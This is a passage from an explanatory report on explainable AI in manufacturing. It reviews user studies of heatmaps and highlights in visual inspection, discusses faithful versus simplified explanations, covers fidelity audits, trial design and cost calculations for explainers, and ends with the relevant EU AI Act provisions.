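An explanation that does not help a technician may still help the engineer responsible for the model. An engineer who did not know how the dairy labels were created would see the abrupt switch at 0.5 and have good reason to ask about it. The mining model's use of the day of the month deserves the same attention, because it may reflect a real monthly pattern or a coincidence in the training data. The engineer can retrain the model without the day of the month and compare the forecasts.

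Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues point out in *XALIGN* (2026) that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model. Their interface shows the decision rules of a random forest alongside attributions from TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME, so that experts can see where the explanations conflict with each other or with their own knowledge. Three specialists found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, although the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble relating the rules to the attributions. The researchers used credit and weather data, so the interface still needs a test in a factory. Conflicting explanations are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that the model is flawed. In the motor example, the two versions of SHAP disagree even though the model works as intended.

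Operators can help with this work because they know which sensors ought to matter. Some participants in the mining and pulp study understood the weight matrix and disagreed with the model's priorities. An engineer would want to hear their objections, which could point to a fault in the model or to a relationship in the process that the participants had overlooked.

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues argue that an explanation can increase trust if it features the variables operators consider essential, even if these differ from the ones the model uses. This is risky because it would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful. If the mining dashboard hid the day of the month and presented the operators' favourite sensors as the basis for the model's predictions, nobody in the control room could notice that the model relied on the calendar. The dashboard can instead show those sensors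 as process data, separate from the explanation. If they really are better predictors, the engineer can retrain the model on them and then truthfully include them in the explanation.

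## Highlighting defects for human inspectors

Visual inspection is a favourable case for explanations because an inspector who sees a coloured patch on a photograph of a circuit board can look at that spot and decide whether there is a defect. An operator who reads a list of sensor weights still has to work out what to do about them. Experiments with circuit boards and chocolate bars show how much a highlight can help inspectors, and the harm it does when it marks the wrong place.

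### Forty-eight workers and 200 circuit boards

Senoner and colleagues ran the Siemens experiment in the summer of 2021 and published it in December 2024. The 56 participants were the whole available workforce of one shift, including quality engineers and team leaders. The analysis covers 48 of them, who averaged 13.8 years of work experience. Workers were randomly assigned to see either the quality score alone (22) or the score and the heatmap (26). They all had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 photographs, 28 of which showed a defective board.

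Because so few boards were defective, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives faultless and defective boards equal weight:

Balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of faultless boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

Approving everything gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. In the table, "model alone" means rejecting every board with a score below 90, without asking a worker. The third row follows from the first two.

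| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Faultless boards approved | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Correct scores followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong scores overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

On average, workers with the heatmap found about 26 of the 28 defective boards, compared with 23 for workers without it. They rejected fewer than one faultless board each, while workers without the heatmap rejected about eight. Balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher with the heatmap (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), and even a gain of 3.3 points would be worthwhile.

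The two groups worked at about the same speed, but the analysis left out six people who ran out of time. The supplement by Senoner and colleagues shows that five of them saw only the score, so the heatmap may have saved time that the speed comparison doesn't capture. The gain in balanced accuracy was significant under all the exclusion rules the researchers applied, but the gain in defect detection was not significant under one combination of rules.

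About 95% of the mistakes that the heatmap prevented were cases of workers overruling a correct score. Workers with the score alone did this about 13 times each, and workers with the heatmap did it about three times. The model was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, with three false alarms and two missed defects, and on those boards the heatmap prevented only half a mistake per worker.

Workers with the score alone made about 13 mistakes, so they would have done better by following the model, which made five. Workers with the heatmap made about three. The researchers had not told anyone how accurate the model was, and perhaps that information alone would have stopped workers from overruling some correct scores. The heatmap group also recognised wrong scores more often, and knowing the model's accuracy probably wouldn't have helped with that. But the model got only five images wrong, which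 is too few to show how workers would cope with the variety of errors a model makes over a year.

### Why this heatmap suited this task

The model calculated the quality score by comparing images with photographs of faultless boards, using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of image similarity. In the heatmap, areas that resembled a faultless board were blue, and areas that differed were yellow, orange or red.

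Like the model, the workers compared each board with a picture of a faultless one. If a component was missing, the similarity fell and the heatmap coloured the empty spot, where the worker could see the gap. The model used nearly the same evidence as the worker needed, so the heatmap didn't have to be translated, unlike the Fourier transforms in the Porto metro messages.

The match was not perfect, because a difference is not always a defect. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of wrong scores. A worker who looks at a coloured patch and finds dust can approve the board. The heatmap might also help workers catch defects that the model misses, since one small wrong component could produce a visible patch even though it may hardly lower the similarity of the whole photograph. The researchers do not report whether this happened on the two defective boards that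 the model missed.

The study also did not measure the heatmap's fidelity or report how often the heatmap marked the actual defect, so it cannot show how much usefulness depends on fidelity.

Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap adds no information "from an AI perspective", since both groups saw the same score, but the location is new information for the worker. The experiment had no placebo heatmap, comparable to the random features in the fraud-analyst study, and no group that received a location without an explanation of the score. So the workers may have benefited from understanding the score or simply from knowing where to look. A factory manager may not care which, but the difference matters when the highlight is wrong.

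A repeat of the experiment with people recruited online suggests that the benefit does not require experience with circuit boards. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score, and 87.6% with both the score and the heatmap. These participants overruled 79.1% of the wrong scores with the heatmap and 65.8% without it. Even with the heatmap, they did worse than the model alone. The sample was selective, since only 430 of the 861 people who started remained in the analysis.

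### Radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions

In the same paper, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. A neural network gave each X-ray a score, and 52 of the radiologists also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap.

The heatmap did not help radiologists find more disease, since both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The improvement came entirely from healthy X-rays. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of these with the heatmap and 68% without it, so the heatmap could spare some patients an unnecessary follow-up scan.

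The heatmap also did not help radiologists catch the network's mistakes. Those who saw it overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those who saw only the score. The network was wrong on only five X-rays, so the gap is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and the paper reports no significance test for it. This is weak evidence that heatmaps cause over-reliance, but the benefit seen at Siemens was clearly absent.

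One likely reason is that there is no picture of the same patient's chest without a lesion. The circuit-board heatmap marked differences that a worker could check against a reference photograph. Grad-CAM marks areas that raised the network's score for a lesion, and the radiologist still has to decide whether a shadow there is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps resembled those of two other explainers, with average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. The result therefore depends less on the choice of explainer, but explainers that agree can still misrepresent the network.

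The radiologists' results fit a wider pattern. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar highlights on images. Highlights usually helped people judge the image only when the AI was right, but usually helped them judge the AI, for example by predicting its output, only when it was wrong. An inspector's main job is to judge the image, so the Siemens workers' success when the scores were wrong is unusual. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also reports both positive and negative effects of explainability.

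### Chocolate bars with boxes in the wrong place

Good models and explainers rarely produce wrong highlights, so an experiment with a real system may include too few to study. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld simulated the AI and placed the highlights by hand. Each of their two experiments had 30 people from a university participant pool in Dresden, with an average age of about 25.

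Participants inspected photographs of a mould that held 81 chocolate bars in three rows. A faulty mould had one small defect, such as an air bubble, a hair or a fracture. Before each photograph, participants saw a message with the AI's classification of the chocolate as faulty or not. They then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In half of the trials with AI support, a red box also marked the supposed defect whenever the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty.

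The researchers created five conditions. The last two columns give the participants' error rates with the message alone, followed by those with the boxes.

| Condition | Real fault? | AI message | Red box | Share of images | Errors, experiment 1 | Errors, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Yes | Faulty | On the fault | 47% | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | Yes | Faulty | On an intact bar | 10% | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
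| Miss | Yes | Okay | None | 10% | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| Correct rejection | No | Okay | None | 23% | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% |
| False alarm | No | Faulty | On an intact bar | 10% | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |

Across all images in the first experiment, the boxes cut the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% and the average decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. But when the box was misplaced, participants missed the real fault 27.4% of the time, compared with 17.2% when they saw only the message. The differences for misses, correct rejections and false alarms could be due to chance.

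Some faults in the first experiment were much easier to see than others, and the lighting varied across the mould. For the second experiment, the researchers copied a single bar to every position and used only fractures, the hardest fault to spot. They also increased the number of images with each kind of AI support from 90 to 150. Both the benefit and the harm were greater than in the first experiment. Errors over all images fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, but with misplaced boxes participants missed more than half of the faults.

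The participants seem to have made these mistakes because they treated the box as the AI's only evidence of a fault. When they found an intact bar inside it, they often concluded that the AI was wrong and approved the mould, so a wrong explanation led them to reject a correct output. They were not trusting the AI's decision too much, because the message in the misplaced-highlight condition correctly announced a fault, and anyone who accepted it without looking would have been right every time.

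### How a highlight narrows the search

Eye tracking supports this account. The table shows what participants did when a fault was present but the box was misplaced, and what they did with the corresponding images when they saw only the message.

| | Message alone | With misplaced box |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent searching the rest of the mould, experiment 1 | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Images on which they looked at the fault, experiment 1 | 85.8% | 75.5% |
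| Time spent searching the rest of the mould, experiment 2 | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Images on which they looked at the fault, experiment 2 | 74.9% | 53.6% |

Total decision times in this condition hardly changed, because participants used the time they saved to examine the empty box. A factory that recorded only decision times would see nothing unusual. Participants varied widely in how much they searched. Most searched at least part of the mould, and only a few stopped searching almost completely.

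Approving a mould after checking only the highlighted box is a sensible shortcut for false alarms. In the second experiment, the boxes cut decision times for false alarms from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds without increasing errors. But a misplaced highlight looks the same as a false alarm until someone finds the fault elsewhere on the mould.

Psychologists have studied this problem for about three decades under the name visual cueing. An indirect cue, such as the quality score or the AI message, indicates that something may be wrong, while a direct cue, such as a heatmap or a box, also indicates where. People find more targets in the marked area but often miss targets elsewhere, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld cite examples from mammography, luggage screening and endoscopic surgery.

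According to a review of this research, the conditions that make a cue helpful also make it risky. People rely more on a cue when it is usually right and when the task is hard. The cue's design also matters. In one study of tumours in radiological images, readers found more tumours inside a full circle than inside a dashed one, but they missed more tumours outside it. A better model or a clearer highlight may therefore leave inspectors less prepared for the occasional mistake.

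A few misplaced highlights are not reason enough for a factory to remove them all. In the second experiment, a correct box lowered the error rate by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one raised it by 24.8. If people kept behaving the same way, boxes on correctly reported faults would do more harm than good only if over half were misplaced, compared with about 18% in the experiment. But this calculation treats all faults as equally serious. If an explainer regularly misplaces the box for one dangerous type of fault, more of those faults could reach customers even as the overall error rate falls.

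The conditions were also artificial in ways that could change the size of the effect. The participants were not professional inspectors, and two thirds of the moulds contained a fault, far more than on most production lines. No mould contained more than one fault. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld mention another study by their group in which the AI sometimes highlighted only some of several faults, and a few participants stopped looking once they saw one highlighted.

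The Siemens and chocolate results are compatible. When the box was right, it helped the chocolate inspectors, just as the heatmap helped the factory workers. The Siemens study included no deliberately misplaced heatmaps, and its workers had long experience and a reference photograph beside every board. Such knowledge may partly protect people from AI errors. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), a study of visual defects in video games, found that the AI's errors lowered people's accuracy but that detailed background knowledge reduced the harm.

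### Three reasons a highlight can be wrong

An inspector who finds nothing wrong at a highlighted spot cannot tell what happened from that spot alone. A hypothetical example from circuit-board inspection shows the possibilities.

| Cause | What happened | What the inspector can find out | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model erred | The model reacted to a reflection on a faultless board, and the heatmap marks the reflection. | The marked spot is sound, and a full search finds no defect. The inspector can overrule the model. | Whether the same reflection will cause more false alarms |
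| The explainer misreported a correct model | The model reacted to a missing resistor, but the heatmap marks a sound area. | The marked spot is sound, but a full search finds the missing resistor. The inspector can confirm the rejection. | That the model used the right evidence |
| The model was right for a wrong reason | The board lacks a resistor, but the model reacted to a sticker common on defective boards in the training data. The heatmap marks the sticker. | The sticker is harmless, but a full search finds the missing resistor. The inspector can confirm the rejection. | That the model would approve the same board without the sticker |

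Approving the board is justified only if the alarm was false, and the inspector has to search the whole board to know that. If the highlighted area contains no defect, the inspector has reason to check the rest of the board, though the chocolate experiments suggest that people tend not to.

By searching the board, the inspector can tell a false alarm from the other two cases but can't tell those two apart, because in both the board has a defect outside the highlight. The inspector might notice over many boards that the heatmap keeps marking stickers. An engineer could then cover the sticker in the image and run the model again. If the model now approves the board, it was probably relying on the sticker. If the output changes only when the engineer fills in the missing resistor, the explainer is more likely at fault. Such edits can produce unnatural images, so the engineer should try several.

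The difference determines what needs repair. If the explainer is at fault, the factory can replace it and keep the model. If the model relies on stickers, a different explainer won't help, and the model may fail as soon as the supplier changes the stickers. This is why, in their wafer-map audit, Jia and colleagues want heatmaps to help engineers check whether a classifier uses evidence of a defect or merely tends to predict defects in certain places.

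People can form useful suspicions about a model from highlights when they have time to examine it. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) describes a small study of live heatmaps in augmented reality. One participant moved closer to a can of beans, saw that much of the heatmap covered the text, and guessed that the model used information in the text. Another, after seeing the heatmaps, wanted to record more data to improve the detection. An inspector with ten seconds per board has less time for this, and a guess about the model still needs to be tested.

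If the model misses a defect, it may show no box, leaving the inspector with no highlight to question. In the chocolate experiments, participants approved faultless moulds slightly faster when the system could show boxes, although none appeared on those images, perhaps because the missing box reassured them. When the AI missed a fault, the boxes did not significantly increase errors. But in the second experiment the error rate was 7.8 points higher with boxes, and a study of 30 people could easily fail to confirm an effect of that size.

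An explainer can also highlight the real defect when the model relied on something else. The inspector then makes the right decision and has no reason to doubt the explanation. The highlight helps with that board, but it hides the model's reliance on other features, which could cause mistakes on later boards.

### Newer work on inspection screens

Recent industrial work more often proposes designs than measures inspectors' performance. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) draws on two years of workshops and interviews with technology providers and manufacturers, including automotive, aerospace and coating companies. In the proposed design, an AI continuously labels samples, inspectors confirm or override individual labels, and a timeline shows when they did so. If inspectors also marked where each defect was, this record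 could reveal that they keep finding defects outside the highlighted area. Oppermann and colleagues have not yet tested the concept in a factory.

The heatmap could also be explained in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people rated explanations from seven scenarios, one of which used a heatmap of a circuit board. Text written by a language model raised their perceived understanding by 0.35 points and their perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The participants did not inspect any boards for defects, so the ratings cannot show whether the text would help an inspector deal with a misplaced highlight. More trust could even make inspections worse if it led inspectors to search less.

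Aharari (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, proposes showing less explanation when the model is confident. The proposal draws on two food-production systems, one that checks the size and weight of frozen seafood portions and one that checks colour-changing oxygen indicators in packages. The suggested starting points are:

- Above 90% confidence, the screen shows only the verdict and a few figures.
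- Between 60% and 90%, it adds subtle overlays and lets the operator open more detail.
- At 60% or below, it automatically shows the location, measurements and uncertainty. For high-risk products, it does this at any confidence up to 90%.

This would spare operators many unnecessary highlights, including some misplaced ones. But it depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Under these rules, if the model missed a dangerous defect with 95% confidence, the operator's screen would show only "OK". Aharari has only outlined an evaluation with users.

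## Choosing, testing and monitoring explanations in deployment

Before choosing an explainer, a factory has to decide how much fidelity it will give up for an explanation that is easier to use.

### Should users get a simpler but less faithful explanation?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against trading faithfulness for simplicity. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model's calculation completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and readers can't tell which cases those are.

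Rudin also disputes that accuracy requires a black box. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of data with meaningful columns. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. She suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well.

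Rudin's case for readable models fits tables of sensor readings better than photographs, although she also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples. Readable models take more expert work to build, and their explanations are always faithful but not always useful. The dairy-valve model, for example, was readable but showed only the rule behind its labels. A factory can test Rudin's claim by training a readable model and a black box on the same data and comparing the cost of their errors.

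Google (2020) argued in its comments on the draft of NIST's four principles that meaningful explanations often need simplification, generalisation or analogy. Its example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. A literal account of how those weights produced one output would be incomprehensible, and a model simple enough to read would be much less accurate at many tasks. Google wanted the requirements to depend on risk, so that a loan decision might need a strict explanation and a film recommendation none. Google has a commercial interest in looser rules, but its point about GPT-3 is still valid.

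In a study of fake product reviews, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (October 2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues argue that an explanation should make sense within the user's own reasoning instead of mirroring the model. They interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews and identified cues such as first-hand detail, a coherent story and the reviewer's likely intent. They had a language model write explanations around these cues. In a comparison with 166 online participants, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

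These are ratings, so they measure plausibility more than usefulness. The classifier could base its verdict on punctuation while the text gives a convincing explanation about the reviewer's intent. Naveed and colleagues warn that free-form text can over-persuade people without helping them understand.

A middle position is to require an explanation to pass a fidelity test before designers adapt it to its users. No single threshold suits every model and test, but a factory can at least reject an explainer that does no better than chance.

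### Developers, operators and auditors

A developer wants to find faults in the model, including any reliance on reasons no expert would accept. A readable model is best for this because the developer can inspect every step. Explanations built from users' own reasoning are the least suitable, because they can leave out the faults. For example, if a classifier relies on stickers but its explanations mention only what inspectors care about, the developer won't learn about the stickers.

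The case for simplification is strongest for an operator who has ten seconds per case and can't read a full record. The operator's explanation can omit minor reasons, but it shouldn't replace the main ones. Merging the ore-crushing machine's twenty particle-size contributions into one entry for coarser ore hides detail without adding anything false. An explanation that blamed a worn roller would be false if the optimiser had no data on wear, even if the reason sounded familiar.

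The factory can still show operators helpful information that the model didn't use. For example, a separate program could mark likely defects. The screen should label each mark as a place to check, not as an explanation of the quality score, and the factory should measure how often the marks are right. Without that label, inspectors may dismiss a correct alarm when the marked spot has no defect, as in the chocolate experiments.

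An auditor has to check claims made by people with an interest in the result. A readable model makes this easier. The models that deceived LIME and SHAP show why a vendor's post-hoc explanations are weaker evidence. Google suggests that general documentation of a system's design and limits, or an outside analysis after an incident, may be more useful than an explanation of every output. That could work if the auditor has access to the model, the explainer and the stored inputs. The auditor also needs a record of what the operator saw, since even a poor explanation can be the reason for the operator's decision.

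A minimum fidelity requirement works for all three roles if the test covers what the explanation is meant to show. An operator's heatmap meant to mark only the main region needs to get that region right, while a developer's attribution has to meet a higher standard because it ranks all 22 inputs.

### Begin with the user's decision

EXPLAIN, a research project with 15 partners in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands, developed explanations for eight industrial uses between 2022 and 2025. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, recommends three phases: study the users' work, build prototypes, then evaluate them with users and revise them. In the first phase, researchers asked about the process, its risks, and whether operators trusted their existing systems. They then rewrote the requirements as questions a user might ask.

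For visual inspection, operators wanted to know which criterion a product had failed, which part was responsible and where it appeared in the camera image. They also needed to know who had labelled the training data and when the model was last updated. A heatmap shows only the location in the image.

A good description of the decision names the user, the options, the time available and the cost of each error. For example, an inspector has ten seconds to approve or reject a board, and a missed defect costs €50. If an explanation couldn't change what the inspector does, the inspector's screen doesn't need one. The EXPLAIN Project also advises companies to get the model working well before adding explanations, and to check whether fixed rules or ordinary statistics would solve the problem without AI.

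### Choose content and form for each role

Designers often misjudge what users will prefer. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) developed explanations for a car maker's goodwill payments, which are voluntary contributions to customers' repair costs. Two of the researchers worked at BMW, which funded the study. The researchers expected staff to prefer rules, because the department already used a rule-based system. Staff preferred feature attributions, and wanted them as text instead of charts, although the text only ranked the features and didn't show how much each one contributed. Managers were more interested in individual cases than the researchers had expected.

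The study used two surveys. The first described the types of explanation in words, and respondents showed little preference among them, perhaps because they didn't understand how the types differed. The second showed four designs with realistic cases to 23 people: 11 who use the model's output, six who build the model and six who scrutinise it. About half of the answers favoured one text design, well above the quarter expected by chance. A factory that surveys its staff should therefore show them realistic screens.

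Haas and colleagues conclude that the explanations significantly increased trust. But the test they report only compared the three groups with each other and found no significant difference, which can't show that trust rose. The typical participant did agree that their trust had increased and that they could work faster with the explanation, but the study reports no measurement of their speed.

*A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses such ratings to help select an explainer. Users rate explanations from several explainers for trust and satisfaction, and the tool combines the ratings into a "degree of trust-satisfaction" for each one. The calculation can account for users' expertise. Reis and colleagues tried the tool on a supply-chain demand problem at a large automotive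 electronics company and compared the views of the company's experts with those of academic researchers.

Reis and colleagues call the tool application-grounded because it uses real users and a real business task. But its score doesn't include fidelity or any measure of better decisions, such as smaller planning errors or lower stock costs. A placebo explanation could score well, since placebos have satisfied people about as much as informative explanations in other experiments. It is reasonable to use ratings to rule out designs that users can't read, but not to choose the final one.

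For a circuit-board line, the choices might look like this:

| Role | Decision | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Approve or reject this board | Location of the suspected defect and a picture of a faultless board | Heatmap beside the photograph, visible at once |
| Developer | Release the model or retrain it | Full explanations for many boards, errors by type of defect and fidelity scores | Interactive report |
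| Auditor | Decide whether the system meets its requirements | Software versions, test results, stored explanations and overrides | Searchable record |

The explainer also has to be fast enough. In the goodwill system, Kernel SHAP took about 25 seconds and up to 10 gigabytes of memory. The delay was acceptable because staff didn't need the explanation immediately, but it would be too long for an inspector who has ten seconds per board.

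### Audit fidelity before the user trial

The EXPLAIN Project recommends evaluating the model and the explanation separately, and notes that operators often don't distinguish between them. Only the fidelity audit can be done without operators. Haas and colleagues included one and report that their chosen explainer was faithful and stable.

Some selection methods rely on computed scores alone. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) compares explainers for very small computers by their fidelity, their stability and the computing power they are estimated to need. A language model proposes up to five explainers from a description of the users. The method then drops any explainer if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the others. The researchers tested the method on images of skin lesions, but not with users or on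 a physical device.

Dehghani and colleagues rescale each component of their fidelity score to the range between the worst and best candidates, so the best candidate can get a high score even if all of them are poor. An audit therefore needs a fixed reference point. The researchers also remove image regions by blurring them, and the wafer-map audit showed that blurring can change which explainer ranks first.

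A factory's audit should include at least these checks:

- **Random order.** The explanation has to beat a random ranking of inputs for the same model.
- **Two ways of removing inputs.** If the ranking of explainers changes, an engineer should decide which replacement values are realistic for the product.
- **Randomised weights.** The explanation has to change when the model's learned weights change.
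- **Repeated runs.** The main reason shouldn't change when the explainer runs again on the same case.
- **Each type of fault.** The explainer has to pass for every dangerous type of defect, not only on average.
- **The final screen.** If a language model turns attributions into text, someone has to compare the text with the numbers.

### Run a trial with three versions of the screen

The trial should use the people who will do the job, their normal time limit and cases whose true condition the factory knows. Past cases are the safest choice, because a placebo on a live line could let defects through. Each person works with three versions, in varied order:

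1. the model's score alone;
2. the score and the explanation;
3. the score and a placebo that looks like the explanation, such as a heatmap from a different board.

Participants shouldn't know that one version is a placebo. The explanation is useful if people do better with it than with the score alone. If they also do better with it than with the placebo, its content probably accounts for at least part of the benefit. If the explanation and the placebo help equally, people may simply be looking at the board longer, and a reminder to check it might work as well for less money.

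The trial's main result should be the cost of errors and time. The factory should also report how often people overruled correct scores and accepted wrong ones. The model may make too few mistakes to measure this, so the trial needs extra cases in which the score is wrong or the highlight is misplaced. Analysts should report results from these cases separately and weight them by how often such cases occur in production. Even then, people may behave differently when errors are unusually common.

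A trial also needs enough defects. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of defects with the score alone and the factory hopes for 90% with the explanation. By a standard calculation, the trial needs about 200 defective boards per version to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If 2% of boards are defective and inspectors judge 1,000 a day, that takes ten days per version, or thirty days for all three. The trial may take longer because decisions by the same inspector aren't independent. A factory can save time by adding defective boards from its archive, but this makes defects more common than in normal production.

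### Check whether the explanation pays for its time

A trial provides the numbers for a simple calculation:

Daily benefit = (defects prevented × cost per defect) + (false rejections prevented × cost per rejection) − (cases × extra seconds ÷ 3,600 × hourly wage)

Suppose the explanation adds 15 seconds to each of 1,000 cases a day, which is close to how much TreeSHAP slowed the fraud analysts. The extra 4.17 hours cost about €167 a day at €40 an hour. If a missed defect costs €50 and false rejections don't change, the explanation has to prevent an average of 3.3 missed defects a day to cover that cost.

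An explanation may not be able to prevent enough missed defects to cover its cost. In the trial example, inspectors using the score alone miss four of the 20 defective boards each day, and the explanation would have to prevent all four misses to break even. If it raised detection to 90%, it would prevent two, worth €100, and the factory would lose €67 a day. If each missed defect cost €500, the same improvement would be worth €1,000 a day, for a net gain of €833.

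The factory could also use Aharari's idea and show explanations only when the model is unsure, say for 200 cases a day. The time cost would fall to €33 a day, which one prevented defect a day would cover. This restriction is unnecessary if the explanation doesn't slow people down, as at Siemens, where workers were about as fast with the heatmap as without it.

The formula omits the cost of building and maintaining the explainer. It also works better for frequent, moderately expensive errors than for rare, dangerous ones. For a fault that could injure someone, the factory should set a separate limit on missed cases, so that savings elsewhere can't offset them.

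EXPLAIN's published results don't include the missing figures. ITEA, the European research programme that supported the project, reports in *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* that four prototypes reached technology readiness level 6 or higher, which roughly means a demonstration in a realistic setting. Viking Analytics has released a vibration-monitoring tool, and the manufacturer Prodrive uses an inspection tool internally. ITEA says Prodrive's tool saves time and money in setting up inspections, but gives no amounts. The guidebook reports users' opinions of the explanations rather than measured improvements in their decisions.

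### Monitor overrides, missed faults and drift

Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. A drop may mean that the model has improved or that inspectors have stopped checking. Haas and colleagues recommend watching for one-sided decisions, because people who always follow the system may rely on it too much and people who always reject it may distrust it too much. But following an excellent model nearly every time can be the right choice.

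To tell these apart, the factory needs to know the true condition of a sample of boards. Later tests and customer returns reveal some missed defects, but often too late, and they don't reveal sound boards that inspectors rejected. A second inspector should therefore recheck a random sample of approved and rejected boards without seeing the score, the heatmap or the first decision. The factory can then track:

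- how often people overrule correct outputs and accept wrong ones;
- missed faults, by type and by whether the explanation marked the right place;
- the time per case and how often people open optional explanations;
- changes in the inputs, the scores and the explanations.

Drift means that incoming data no longer resemble the data the model learned from, perhaps because a supplier changed the colour of a component. Explanations can drift too. If the highlighted areas in heatmaps begin to gather in one corner, an engineer should investigate even if accuracy hasn't fallen. Regenerating the explanations for a fixed set of stored images helps to locate the cause. If those explanations change, something in the software has changed, but if only the explanations of new boards change, the cause is more likely to be the boards, the camera or the lighting.

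The EXPLAIN Project recommends tracking the consistency of explanations, users' trust and error rates, and logging how people use the system. It also warns that operators may label similar situations differently, so an expert should review their feedback before anyone uses it for retraining. This review is particularly important when operators can see the explanations, because a misplaced highlight could lead an inspector to label a faulty board as sound, and the next model would learn from that mistake.

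### Retest when the model or explainer changes

Because fidelity scores don't carry over to a new model or explainer, the software that EXPLAIN proposes for managing models has a useful feature: it registers explainers and their performance along with the models. Stored versions let an engineer find out which combination produced a disputed explanation. The necessary tests depend on what has changed:

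| Change | Fidelity audit | User trial |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model, and the screen stays the same | Repeat | Check a set of reference cases with users; repeat the full trial if errors or explanations have clearly changed |
| The factory changes the explainer or its settings, such as SHAP's background data | Repeat | Repeat if users would see different explanations |
| A designer changes the wording, colours or layout | Check that the new display still matches the explainer's result | Repeat |
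| The line gets a new product, camera or sensor | Repeat | Repeat |
| Inexperienced staff take over, or people get less time per case | Not needed | Repeat |

Purchase contracts should require vendors to announce changes to the model and the explainer. Otherwise a routine update could make the earlier tests irrelevant without anyone at the factory knowing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, are directly relevant to explanations. Articles 13 and 14 cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only some of those.

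Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a factory, not the individual worker. The EXPLAIN Project quotes an earlier wording with "users", which could be misread as meaning individual workers. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output.

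Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, override the output and stop the system. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but doesn't require a heatmap or any other explanation for each output.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes critical infrastructure systems (point 2 of Annex III).

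The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left the wording of these three articles alone but changed which industrial systems they cover and when. These are the main cases:

| Industrial system | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera used only for non-safety quality control, such as the appearance of chocolate bars | No, because it is not a safety component | No | – |
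| AI safety component in machinery, such as a system that stops a press when a hand comes near | Not directly; the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law | No | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in a lift or pressure equipment that needs a third-party assessment | Yes, unless the Commission limits them because other product law gives equal protection | No | 2 August 2028 |
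| AI safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | Yes | No, because of the exception for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks by their behaviour | Yes | Yes, if the decision meets the article's conditions | See below |

For the system that evaluates workers, Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the amendment did not postpone it. But that right depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems, which also start on 2 December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

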